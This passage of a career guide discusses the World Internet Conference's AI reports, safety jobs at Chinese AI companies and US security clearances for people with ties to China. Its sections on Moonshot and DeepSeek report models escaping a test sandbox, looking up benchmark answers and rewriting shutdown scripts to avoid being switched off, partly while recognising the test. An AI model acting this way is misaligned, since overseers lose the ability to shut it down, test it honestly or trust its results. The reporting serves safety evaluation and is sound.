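The second report is more technical and omits most of this language. It describes military AI as important but outside its research focus. Neither report discusses how governments use AI to watch or censor their own people, a large omission for a programme whose parent organisation has a censor as its chair. The first report covers invasions of privacy, but its examples are commercial.

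The second report's examples are also one-sided. The real incidents it describes include a deleted company database in the United States, a fake video in an Irish election, and the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. None involves a Chinese developer, and the report doesn't mention GLM-5.3, whose hacking abilities had alarmed foreign testers weeks earlier. American developers publish more about their own failures, which may explain some of the imbalance. Even so, someone who read only this report might think dangerous AI was mainly a Western problem.

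### How a foreign name can help the host

The legitimation objection has four steps:

1. A respected foreigner joins, which makes the host's work look more independent.
2. The host decides what the work covers and how to word it.
3. The foreigner now has something to lose by criticising the host.
4. The host presents the result as a consensus of international experts.

The conference values respected names. A World Internet Conference (2023) list shows a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency as vice-chair and describes another member as a pioneer of the American internet. Membership also helps members publicize themselves. According to the World Internet Conference (2024), they may use the membership title and get access to the conference's media channels.

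Good evidence supports the second step, since neither writing group included anyone based at a foreign institution. Ó hÉigeartaigh may have had a lot of influence as co-lead, but the reports don't identify who approved the final text. Control by a host isn't unique to China. Velasco and colleagues, including Zeng, recommend that countries hosting AI summits keep final authority over what those summits produce. But those summits change hosts, so no single government sets the terms every year.

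A host can also shape a report through its choice of measures. The 2026 report grades 24 countries on 22 aspects of their readiness to govern advanced AI, without giving them overall scores. A country gets credit for requiring developers to register powerful systems before release, regardless of what the regulator checks. China's registration system, which mainly checks content, would presumably count. A system that tested only whether AI could help with biological weapons might also count, though it would do much more to prevent a catastrophe.

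The third step is hard to observe from outside, but there are signs of the fourth. The 2025 report includes one of the conference's own earlier "consensus" documents in its survey of international AI governance, next to statements from the G20 and the OECD. Both reports also recommend a citation that names everyone who contributed, including people who may only have sent comments. Someone who corrected two paragraphs could therefore appear to be an author of the whole text.

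The second report partly deals with this problem by stating that its conclusions are the writing group's and "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". The first has no such disclaimer. Even when a report has one, few people who see a long list of names in a footnote will look for it.

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy expert, makes a broader case against the conference in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China’s latest governance body*. At the first meeting, in 2014, someone slid a draft statement under guests' hotel doors overnight, and few signed it. He writes that the conference neither invited nor welcomed civil society, and that technology companies ignored Amnesty International's request to boycott the 2015 meeting. He thinks Beijing wants to replace the more open bodies that now discuss how to run the internet, although in 2022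 he doubted it would succeed soon. Li's 2022 news report, *China’s World Internet Conference goes ‘international’*, also links the new organisation to Beijing's promotion of its own vision of cyberspace.

Komaitis wrote before the AI programme existed, and some of his criticism applies less well to it. Western AI safety groups, including SaferAI, contributed to the second report, so the programme is open to at least some independent organisations. However, no human rights group appears on either list.

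The objection depends mostly on whether credibility in one field carries over to another. Although a sound report on loss of control contains no defence of censorship, Zhuang chairs the whole conference and can cite its foreign experts as evidence that the world takes it seriously. One more contributor among 22 foreigners probably adds little to that evidence, but a foreign co-lead adds more because the programme has only two leaders.

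### How contact can change what people say

There is a separate risk that the host will influence the expert's opinions. This can happen in private, where the host gains no legitimacy, and an expert whose opinions never change can still lend the host legitimacy.

The fear of losing access is probably the strongest pressure to self-censor. A specialist who can talk to the Cyberspace Administration learns things that colleagues don't, and losing that could damage their research and career, so they might leave a paragraph about surveillance out of an article without being asked. Hospitality is a gentler pressure, because people who have accepted flights and dinners may feel it is rude to embarrass their hosts soon afterwards. After several visits, the specialist may also have Chinese friends who would get into trouble over a guest's remarks. Protecting them is a decent reason for silence, but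 it still leaves readers with less of the truth.

None of this shows that anyone in the programme has changed what they say. An expert who becomes less critical of China after repeated contact may have learned that an earlier criticism was wrong. The researchers who discussed self-censorship in 2022 disagreed about how common it was. Washington also puts similar pressures on its own analysts.

A group of foreign participants can become less critical of its host even if no member changes their mind. Suppose a programme starts with ten people who criticise the host and ten who don't. Each year 60% of the critics return, compared with 90% of the others, because the host invites fewer critics back or fewer of them want to come. After three years, about two critics and seven others remain, so the critics' share has fallen from 50% to about 23%. To outsiders, the experts would seem to have become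 friendlier to China.

Ten of the 12 foreigners who contributed to the programme's first report also contributed to the second. Returning helps people build trust, but it also gives any influence more time to work. The contributor lists can't show which of the two is happening, or why two people didn't return.

As a precaution, specialists can write down their views on Chinese censorship, surveillance and military AI before their first trip, and reread them each year. They should be able to say what evidence led to any change in their views. If they still hold the same views but have stopped expressing them, the contact has probably influenced them.

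### Reasons to take part anyway

The reports describe the programme's aims but not each contributor's reasons for joining, so the argument for taking part has to be based on what the work could achieve.

The best argument for taking part is access to the regulator. Foreign experts can already meet Chinese scientists and company staff through IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus. The director of the Cyberspace Administration leads the World Internet Conference, which also includes researchers from state institutes and the large telecoms companies. China's existing rules barely address catastrophic risk, and the Cyberspace Administration would probably help write any that did. But it isn't clear how often the foreign contributors meet its officials, or whether the officials read the reports.

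The safety text is also useful. The 2026 report found that only about a quarter of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. It recommends common reporting forms, specialist contacts across borders, and agreed criteria and deadlines for responding. Washington and Beijing have not yet published such details for their own incident channel. A Chinese official who wanted to propose them could cite this report, which comes from a body that Zhuang chairs and so may be safer to cite than an American think tank.

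Finally, the conference would probably publish its reports even if no foreign experts contributed. If everyone who cared about loss of control left, the conference would lose some credibility, but its reports might get worse. The second report has more foreign safety experts than the first, more evidence about advanced models and less diplomacy. The improvement may have come from the new contributors, the narrower subject or warmer relations with Washington, and only the drafts would show which.

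Taking part therefore looks most defensible for someone who can point to passages they improved. It is much harder to defend for someone who contributes only their name, because the host gets the same credit without any benefit to the world.

### Tests before accepting an invitation

Most importantly, an expert should ask to see the final text in both languages, with enough time to check it and the right to withdraw their name. The 2025 report, whose recommended citation lists 76 names, puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China. Stanford's AI Index, which it cites, gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion. Chinese uses units of 100 million for large sums, so a translator can easily be off by a factor of ten.

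The expert should also ask for a citation that separates authors from people who sent comments. Velasco and colleagues, for example, mark who contributed most and state that authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation". The conference's second report has a similar disclaimer but puts everyone in one list.

A host may promise freedom to dissent but not allow it, so the promise is worth testing early. The expert could propose a sentence for the report saying that governments can use AI for mass surveillance and censorship, without naming China. If the host refuses, the expert could ask to publish a short note of disagreement with the report. Refusing both would suggest that the host wants tight control over what is published. The expert should also get written confirmation that they may criticise the conference and the Chinese government elsewhere.

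The expert should find out who pays for the report, the travel and any fee, and publish the answer. If the conference won't say, the expert can pay their own way or ask their university to. A co-lead should insist on disclosure in the report itself, because readers will reasonably assume its leaders know where the money came from.

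## Safety jobs inside Chinese AI companies and laboratories

Someone who takes a job at a Chinese developer gives it years of skilled work, while a foreign expert who contributes to a conference report lends the host their name and a few weeks of work. But the employee may get a say in what the developer trains and releases.

80,000 Hours describes two main kinds of safety job at companies. Safety researchers study alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend), robustness, or what happens inside a model. Governance staff assess risks, write internal rules, advise ministries and help draft industry standards. Governance jobs often have unfamiliar titles. For example, DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under titles like "AGI Legal Counsel". If a company has no policy team, 80,000 Hours suggests trying the legal, strategy or government relations staff, or the chief executive's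 office.

| Employer | Possible work | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Engineering, legal and compliance | Paid for outside tests, published a risk policy |
| Alibaba | Qwen models, policy research institute | Signed industry safety commitments |
| Moonshot | Kimi models | Removed cyberattack material from training |
| Z.ai | GLM models | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks |
| ByteDance | New alignment and preparedness team | Signed industry safety commitments |
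| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk evaluation, formal verification | Published a risk framework and test results |
| Peking University | Alignment and Interaction Research Lab | Publishes research on frontier systems |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Technical work on AI risks | Promotes international cooperation on safety |

Dedicated safety jobs still seem scarce. ByteDance's research unit formed its safety team in October 2026 and set out to hire ten researchers worldwide (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). A month earlier, DeepSeek had advertised about 150 jobs for experienced engineers, none of them in AI research (Tao, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, 2026). Someone who wants to work on safety at DeepSeek may have to start as an engineer or a lawyer.

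University posts offer more freedom to choose a topic. Professors can also train students and work with companies, and senior professors can advise the government departments with which many Chinese faculties have close ties. 80,000 Hours recommends that junior researchers join a group that already works on safety, such as Quanshi Zhang's interpretability laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A senior researcher could start a safety project at any laboratory with enough money.

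### What Moonshot and DeepSeek have done

Moonshot had reasons to worry about its model Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model later escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

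For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot is unlikely to want to give up.

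The cuts look more useful when Moonshot's model is compared with a rival's. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and the cuts kept its released model from beating the 85.7% it measured for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. Missing knowledge is also harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, since an attacker would have to find suitable data and train the model on it. Only people who were at Moonshot before training could have influenced this decision, because an outside tester would have arrived too late.

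DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists four main risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and puts it in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after ordinary safety assessments.
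- **L2:** level with the strongest open-weight model or better, but behind the best closed ones. Publishing the weights requires further analysis, safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** level with the best closed models or better. The committee must approve, and the assessment must show a sufficient margin of safety.

These tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model in L2 and a rival then publishes the weights of a more dangerous one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though its capabilities haven't changed. This is reasonable for one company, because withholding a model does less good when attackers can download a better one. But if every developer follows this rule, none of them stops the most dangerous open model from gradually becoming more dangerous.

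A test commissioned by DeepSeek shows that a model in the lowest tier, L1, might still behave unsafely. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area, which would probably put it in L1. Yet it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails, and in 12% with them. Attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100.

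The results without guardrails matter most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without DeepSeek's guardrails. DeepSeek has accepted this point. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the company will run tests without guardrails on every model it plans to release openly. The 40% figure needs some caution because the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test.

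DeepSeek paid for Concordia's work but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Brian Tse, one of the five authors, helped write the original 80,000 Hours guide in 2018. His career suggests that another way to influence a developer is to become the outside expert it hires. But Concordia could test the model only through its public interface, and it published the results in late November, more than three months after the model came out if the "0813" in its name is a release date.

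### Where Chinese practice matches Western practice

Many Western developers have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs but hadn't done so. In total, eight of the 20 signatories had broken that promise, including companies from outside China.

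Chinese safety practice most resembles Western practice in companies' commitments and in the work of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, promised to test models before release and throughout their use. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covered misuse in "frontier fields". That month the laboratory and Concordia published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release. The laboratory has also tested models with many of the methods that American and British evaluators use.

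Chinese companies lag mainly in systematic testing for dangerous capabilities and in publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking by mid-2025 but kept the results to itself. China's testing rules mostly cover content, but an early draft of one national standard also mentioned AI that copies itself or helps make biological weapons. Company staff who help write standards could argue for putting those risks back in.

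DeepSeek's new policy closes part of this gap. The four risks it covers closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek may partly want access to European customers, in which case a lawyer who knows both systems would be unusually useful. Western practice has also weakened in one respect, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

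### The sceptical view from 2023

In April 2023 an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gave a pessimistic account of safety work in China. Its follow-up, *AI Safety in China*, described the field there as almost nonexistent. The writer guessed that 10 to 20 people worked in it, mostly expatriates from the effective altruism movement who were trying to recruit others. The writer thought that this recruiting had failed and that effective altruism was a "toxic brand" in China because people there distrusted the idea of altruism itself.

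One reader of the first essay was more hopeful about the government, arguing that most of China's senior leaders were engineers, who would be more open than Western leaders to a technical conversation about safety. The reader thought emotional appeals, especially from Western intellectuals, would persuade hardly anyone.

The guess of 10 to 20 people is now out of date, since ByteDance alone is trying to hire ten. The industry commitments, the Shanghai framework and DeepSeek's policy also came after that guess. China now has a national AI safety association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. If that account is right, the essay underestimated how much interest already existed in China, perhaps because little of it was connected to effective altruism.

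The writer's warning about the brand has proved more accurate. The new jobs are at companies and state-backed laboratories, and DeepSeek's policy covers systemic risk, economic innovation and the benefits of open source. But people with Western connections have been able to contribute, as Tse did for DeepSeek. A newcomer will probably get further by offering a skill that a Chinese employer wants than by trying to win its staff over to a movement.

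### How a safety job could do harm

Much safety research also makes a product better. A model that follows instructions reliably and ignores malicious text on a website is both safer and easier to sell as an agent. If such work helps a Chinese developer catch up, American developers may respond by speeding up.

"Safety" work may also turn out to be censorship. Engineers can train similar filters to block nerve gas recipes or questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A job advertised with the word 安全 ("safety") could involve either, so applicants may want to ask what the team has blocked recently.

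An employee can also help the company deflect scrutiny, because managers can point to a respected safety team when regulators or journalists ask questions, even if the team has no power to stop a release. This risk is greater for an employee than for an outside evaluator like Concordia, because the employee's salary and promotion depend on the company.

Another concern is how the Chinese state uses AI. The US Commerce Department restricted trade with SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and with Zhipu in January 2025 over alleged help to China's military. Both companies objected. Someone who improves a general-purpose model has little control over who uses it, and none once the weights are public. American developers also sell to their own country's military, so the concern applies to them too.

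People often defend taking these jobs by saying that someone else would fill them anyway. If so, the employee does little to speed up AI development, but may not add much safety either. The defence is strongest for someone who cares more about safety than their likely replacement would, but is no better at making models more capable.

### When the job gives real influence

The main reply to the harm argument is that an employee can do a lot of good under leaders who already care about the risks. But attitudes are hard to change from inside, and 80,000 Hours warns that companies sometimes take safety seriously only after a major incident. An employee may need to be patient for years and have a plan ready for when one happens.

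DeepSeek has an ethics committee with which staff can raise concerns. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. A lawyer or security engineer on the committee could therefore have more influence over a release than a researcher who writes good papers. It isn't clear how the members vote or whether managers can overrule them.

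The better test is whether leaders will accept a loss for safety. Moonshot gave up some of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but it reported that the model was still within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so the cuts probably didn't put off many customers. Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. If DeepSeek's committee withheld the weights of a model that was ready to compete, that would be much stronger evidence than the policy.

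Before accepting a job, an applicant can look for evidence that the safety team has influence. The team should see a model before training ends, have some say over its release and be free to publish at least part of its work. Talking to someone who has left the team would also help. If the safety staff can't name a decision they changed, a new hire probably won't have much influence.

### What the Entity List means for an employee

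The trade restrictions on Zhipu and SenseTime come from the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list, which also include Huawei and the Beijing Academy of AI.

The list restricts exports rather than employment, so joining Z.ai doesn't in itself break American law. But sharing some software and technical knowledge also counts as exporting. An American who brought unpublished methods from a previous employer might need a licence to share them, though published research is generally exempt. American universities and companies may also avoid joint projects that would be legal, because checking them takes time and lawyers. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, who often want to compare results with colleagues abroad.

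The restrictions apply to the organisation, so they stop affecting an employee who leaves, but the job stays on their CV. Besides limiting work with American partners, the job could make it harder to get an American security clearance, according to 80,000 Hours. An American who hopes to work in government later could lose that option, while a Chinese researcher who expects to stay in China may lose very little.

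An employer can also be added to the list after someone has accepted a job there. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI were both added in early 2025, so people they hired in 2023 could not have considered the listing when they accepted. Moonshot could be added next, since the White House accused it in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips.

### How citizenship changes the choice

Few of these jobs formally require Chinese citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours. Citizenship matters most at the university departments and think tanks that advise ministries, where the strongest candidates have usually studied at top Chinese universities and often have a technical degree. Companies and technical laboratories are more open to foreigners, and China has introduced a visa for foreign technical staff. Still, it is hard to get promoted anywhere in China without good Chinese.

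Foreigners can also apply to Chinese companies' offices abroad. According to an older version of the 80,000 Hours guide, many of the researchers at Baidu's former laboratory in Silicon Valley weren't Chinese. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that ByteDance's new safety team has hubs in both China and the United States. A job at the American hub would avoid a move to China, but would probably involve less contact with the people there who decide what to release.

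Some of the most important safety work may become harder for foreigners to join. MiniMax found that its new model, M4, could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. It left some capabilities out of the public version and will offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax may still let its own foreign staff work on such capabilities. But if other developers also restrict dangerous capabilities to Chinese institutions, Chinese citizens will have a growing advantage in the jobs where a safety researcher could do the most good.

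## US security clearances and contacts in China

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. Many federal jobs on China require one, and applicants must be American citizens. The years abroad and Chinese friends that make someone a good specialist can also make a clearance harder to get. So can a past job at a Chinese company on the Entity List or marriage to a Chinese citizen.

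### From job offer to decision

People can't apply for a clearance by themselves. A government agency, or a company that does classified work for one, has to sponsor them for a particular job. An employer may therefore reject an applicant with strong ties to China before the process starts, because it would rather hire someone who is easier to clear.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, education, relatives, money and foreign travel, much of it covering the past seven to ten years. It also asks about foreigners with whom the applicant has close or continuing contact. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview the applicant. For higher levels of access, they also interview people who know the applicant. Time spent living in China is harder to check than time spent in the United States, because American investigators can't easily question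 a Chinese landlord or professor.

Officials called adjudicators then decide the case under Directive 4, whose 13 guidelines cover subjects such as debt, drug use and foreign influence. The Security Executive Agent (2017), who sets clearance policy, issued the directive for all agencies. Adjudicators must consider everything they know about a person, good and bad. No single issue disqualifies someone automatically, as RAND explains, but one can be enough for a refusal, and any doubt counts against the applicant. An adjudicator who thinks a particular risk is manageable can recommend approval with an exception.

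When the Defense Department plans to refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, it sends the employee a statement of its reasons. The employee can reply and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and either side can appeal the judge's decision. The office publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. Other agencies use the same guidelines but have their own review procedures.

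### What the foreign influence guideline covers

The guideline addresses the risk that an applicant has divided loyalties, or that a foreign government could manipulate or pressure a loyal applicant, for example by threatening a relative. Adjudicators also consider which country is involved, including whether it tries to get secrets from Americans.

Close contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague is a concern if it increases these risks. So is sharing a home with someone who could become a channel for pressure, whatever that person's citizenship. Large foreign investments and unreported foreign ties can also count against an applicant. Adjudicators may decide that a concern is no longer serious enough for a refusal, which they call mitigation, for six reasons:

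- The relationship, the country and the foreigner's position make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between that person and the United States.
- The foreign tie is very weak, or the applicant's American ties are so deep that they would choose the United States.
- Contact is both casual and infrequent.
- The contact is official American business, or the agency's head or a delegate has approved it.
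- The applicant has promptly followed their agency's rules on reporting foreign contacts.
- Foreign property or business interests are too small or routine to give anyone a hold over the applicant.

For people with family in China, this list is less generous than it sounds. The Appeal Board has held that an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion, and it treats China as hostile.

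### Decisions on applicants with ties to China

In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026), a mechanical engineer lost his security clearance case because he was close to his parents in China and spoke to them once or twice a week. Judge Harvey accepted that the engineer had strong ties to the United States. He had an American doctorate and excellent work reviews, and he, his wife and their three daughters were American citizens. His mother had retired from a hospital's front desk, and his father, a former government clerk, had had a stroke.

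Harvey reasoned that the Chinese government could pressure the engineer by stopping any pension or other benefits his parents received. His parents' obscurity didn't help his case, because the Appeal Board considers how close a relationship is, not whether Chinese officials have noticed it. The engineer's parents-in-law had also been a concern, but they had moved to the United States by 2025, and Harvey didn't count them against him. Harvey stressed that the refusal was not a judgement of the engineer's loyalty.

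Another applicant's ties to China all came through his wife, who was born there but had become an American citizen. Ross (2025) granted him a clearance that December in *ISCR Case No. 24-02470*. The couple had a disabled child and about $400,000 in assets in the United States, and he shared no language with her retired parents.

The Appeal Board reversed the decision less than three months later, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026). The wife had cut her video calls with her parents from one every week or two to about one a month to help her husband's application. The board gave this little weight because her relationship with her parents hadn't changed. She also spoke every week to a cousin who had grown up with her like a sister, and Ross had not analysed that relationship. The board presumes that people care about their spouse's immediate family,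 even if they rarely talk to them.

Professional ties can be easier to overcome than family ties. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) granted a clearance to a Spanish-born professor who had founded American companies with two Chinese former students. One student had since left the business, keeping about 2% of it. The other had cut the professor's stake in their company from 30% to 5%. The professor had told the government about both companies and had visited China only two or three times, for conferences. Hale contrasted him with applicants whose relatives a foreign government could threaten.

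The professor had also advised Spanish government institutes. He resigned from two of their boards after his hearing, the day before the judge stopped accepting evidence, and Hale gave him credit for this. So a late change can help if it really ends a foreign tie, though Spain's low security risk probably helped too.

Some older decisions were more lenient toward applicants with family in China. Matchinski (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 15-05618*, granted a clearance to a woman whose father-in-law lived there, because neither she nor her husband was close to him or in regular contact. Under earlier guidelines, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2013) cleared an American-born man with a Chinese wife and parents-in-law in China. But in May 2026 a judge at the same office denied a clearance to a woman whose ties included quarterly contact with her 84-year-old mother-in-law, a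 retired professor.

Judges may have become stricter, but there are too few cases to tell. The February reversal already matters, though, because Harvey quoted it in the engineer's case.

### An invented applicant

Suppose Maya, an American, studied at a university in Beijing for two years and married a Chinese man there. They now live in Washington, and he calls his parents in Chengdu every week. She exchanges messages with several Chinese AI researchers every month. A defence contractor has offered her a job that requires a clearance.

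| Fact | Why it matters | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Two years in Beijing | Hard to check, and she made lasting contacts there | Full records and Americans who knew her there |
| Chinese husband | They share a home, and he has close family in China | His own life and career in the United States |
| His parents in Chengdu | China's government could threaten them | Moving to the United States, or a relationship that was always distant |
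| Chinese researchers | They might want technical information or work for the state | Full disclosure, a clear professional purpose, few close friendships |

Her main problem is that her husband's parents live in Chengdu. If she applied now, the 2026 decisions suggest she would probably be denied a clearance, even though she was born in America and has done nothing wrong. Her husband shouldn't call his parents less often to help her, because that would hurt the family and probably wouldn't improve her chances. She would have a much better chance if his parents moved to Washington.

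Maya's research contacts look easier to explain. Messages about published papers are less worrying than paid work for a Chinese laboratory, and she can show what the contacts were for. She would have more difficulty if one of the researchers worked for China's military or had become a close friend. The guidelines also cover outside activities, including unpaid work with groups that discuss foreign affairs or protected technology, so she should expect questions if she helps to organise an unofficial AI dialogue.

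She should have started keeping records when she arrived in Beijing. Useful records include:

- her addresses, the dates of her trips, and who paid for her studies and travel;
- each regular contact's name and employer, how they met, and roughly how often they talk;
- any job offer, gift or request for information that isn't public, and any unusual interest from officials;
- a few people now in the United States who knew her in Beijing.

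Notes on contacts in China should be brief and factual, and they should be kept outside the country, because a list of a foreigner's Chinese friends could get those friends into trouble.

Hiding a contact would probably hurt Maya's application more than the contact itself. Under the Security Executive Agent's rules, an applicant who refuses to answer fully and truthfully will normally be denied a clearance. If Maya leaves someone out by mistake, correcting the form before an investigator asks about it counts in her favour. It would also help if she had obeyed Chinese law while she lived there, since someone could use an offence to blackmail her.

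### Whether time in China rules out a government career

According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has warned that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese people, could make a clearance harder to get. The recent decisions support her warning about close contact. They are less clear about time in China, because the main concern in all of them was the applicant's relationships.

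80,000 Hours warns that even a visit to China could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. But the directive doesn't list a visit as a reason for refusal, and the professor got his clearance after several visits. The engineer had made four family trips to China since 2018, but they weren't among the government's stated reasons for refusing him. A visit might still put off an employer who has another good candidate.

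Matt Pottinger is the usual example of someone who reached a senior US government job after working in China. He reported from Beijing for Reuters and The Wall Street Journal from 1998 to 2005, and became deputy national security adviser in September 2019. So seven years in China don't rule out a senior job, but he had also served as a Marine intelligence officer in between. He worked for Western news organisations, and 80,000 Hours expects their former staff to have less trouble than people from organisations affiliated with the Chinese government. His case also doesn't show how many others the government turned away.

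The Boren Awards provide better evidence that the government wants people with this experience. The programme pays for Americans to study languages and cultures abroad and expects them to work for the federal government afterwards. China is one of the programme's preferred countries, according to 80,000 Hours. An award doesn't guarantee a clearance. Applicants should also check whether the programme currently pays for study in mainland China.

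Toner's warning and the Boren Awards are compatible because the government wants officials who know Chinese but worries about those with loved ones in China. A year of language study followed by occasional messages to classmates is probably a small problem, while having parents or parents-in-law there is a large one.

Suppose, using made-up percentages, that two years in Beijing cut someone's chance of a clearance from 90% to 75%. If they care only about a government job, the experience has to make them at least 1.2 times as useful in it to be worthwhile, which seems easy for a job on China. If they also have parents-in-law in China and their chance falls to 25% instead, the experience has to make them at least 3.6 times as useful. The same stay in Beijing can therefore be worthwhile for one person but not for another.

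Someone who mainly wants to work in government could get a cleared job first and then look for a posting to China. This is a safer way to get to know the country, because the clearance guidelines favour contacts made on official business. But cleared officials have to report many of their foreign contacts, and Chinese researchers may be less open with them. This route would suit someone who wants to advise American negotiators better than someone who wants to do joint research.

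People who study Mandarin in Taiwan avoid living under the Chinese government, but close relationships there can still make it harder to get a clearance. According to Harvey, the Appeal Board reversed another clearance grant in February 2026 because of the applicant's connections to Taiwan.

### Delays and refusal rates

Disputed cases can take years. The engineer applied in December 2024 and got his refusal almost 19 months later. The professor waited nearly three years, including two before the government sent its reasons for concern. The woman with the 84-year-old mother-in-law waited about 32 months. An ordinary application should be much quicker, since it doesn't need a hearing. Some employers will wait, and the engineer kept working for his employer throughout, but a newcomer can't count on that.

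ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, ranks foreign influence among the top reasons for refusing a clearance. The published decisions can't show how often applicants with ties to China are refused, because they leave out people who were cleared without a dispute, withdrew, or never found a sponsor.

The refusal rate for all applicants wouldn't help much either. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants have close family in China, and the government refuses half of them. Those 50 refusals add only half a percentage point to the overall rate, so that rate could be low even if this group's odds were very poor. Useful figures would give refusal rates for applicants with similar ties, separating those with parents in China from those who had only studied there.

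### Which AI policy jobs need a clearance

The estimates below are rough guesses based on the information that each job uses.

| Work | Share of jobs that need a clearance |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | All |
| Defense Department, National Security Council, diplomats | Nearly all |
| China negotiators at the Treasury and the trade representative's office | Most |
| Export control staff at the Commerce Department | Most |
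| Model testers at CAISI | Some |
| Congressional staff | A minority, mainly on defence and intelligence |
| Think tanks | Less than a tenth |
| Policy and safety teams at AI companies | Less than a tenth |
| Unofficial dialogues, translation, philanthropy | Almost none |

The think-tank estimate is based on 80,000 Hours, which expects only a small fraction of jobs at its recommended think tanks to require a clearance. Not having one rules a specialist out of most federal jobs that involve negotiating with China or deciding on chip licences, but out of few jobs that involve publishing research or bringing experts together.

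Maya could therefore turn down the contractor and still have a good career in AI policy. She could study Chinese safety standards at a think tank and brief officials using public sources, though she wouldn't see the classified evidence they use. Her marriage and research contacts might even help her in a job organising dialogues. A graduate without such ties who hopes to join the National Security Council has more reason to worry about how a long stay in China will look.

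### The British system

Britain also requires a sponsor. Its main clearance levels are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top secret material. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, though departments have some discretion. A British graduate who has just spent two years in Beijing may therefore have a problem even without any lasting Chinese contacts. Some jobs that need a Security Check are open to people who aren't British citizens.

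Unlike the US, Britain doesn't publish a large set of clearance decisions, so an applicant with Chinese parents-in-law has fewer past cases to judge their chances by. They should ask the department's security staff before accepting a job that depends on vetting. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether any jobs at British think tanks need a clearance. Since September 2020 Britain has also vetted Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI, but passing that check only lets them take the course and doesn't give them access to secrets.

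## The China Initiative, visas and travel between the two countries

People who never apply for a clearance can still come under suspicion because of their ties to China. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. The department ended it in February 2022, but researchers with Chinese colleagues still plan around the risk of an investigation.

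### What the prosecutors charged

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so counts differ. Bloomberg analysed the 50 indictments on the department's webpage, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post. The largest group, 38%, accused academics of fraud for not disclosing ties to Chinese universities. Prosecutors charged none of these academics with spying and had dropped almost half of the cases. Only 20% of the indictments alleged economic espionage. In December 2021 the journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published a longer list of 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

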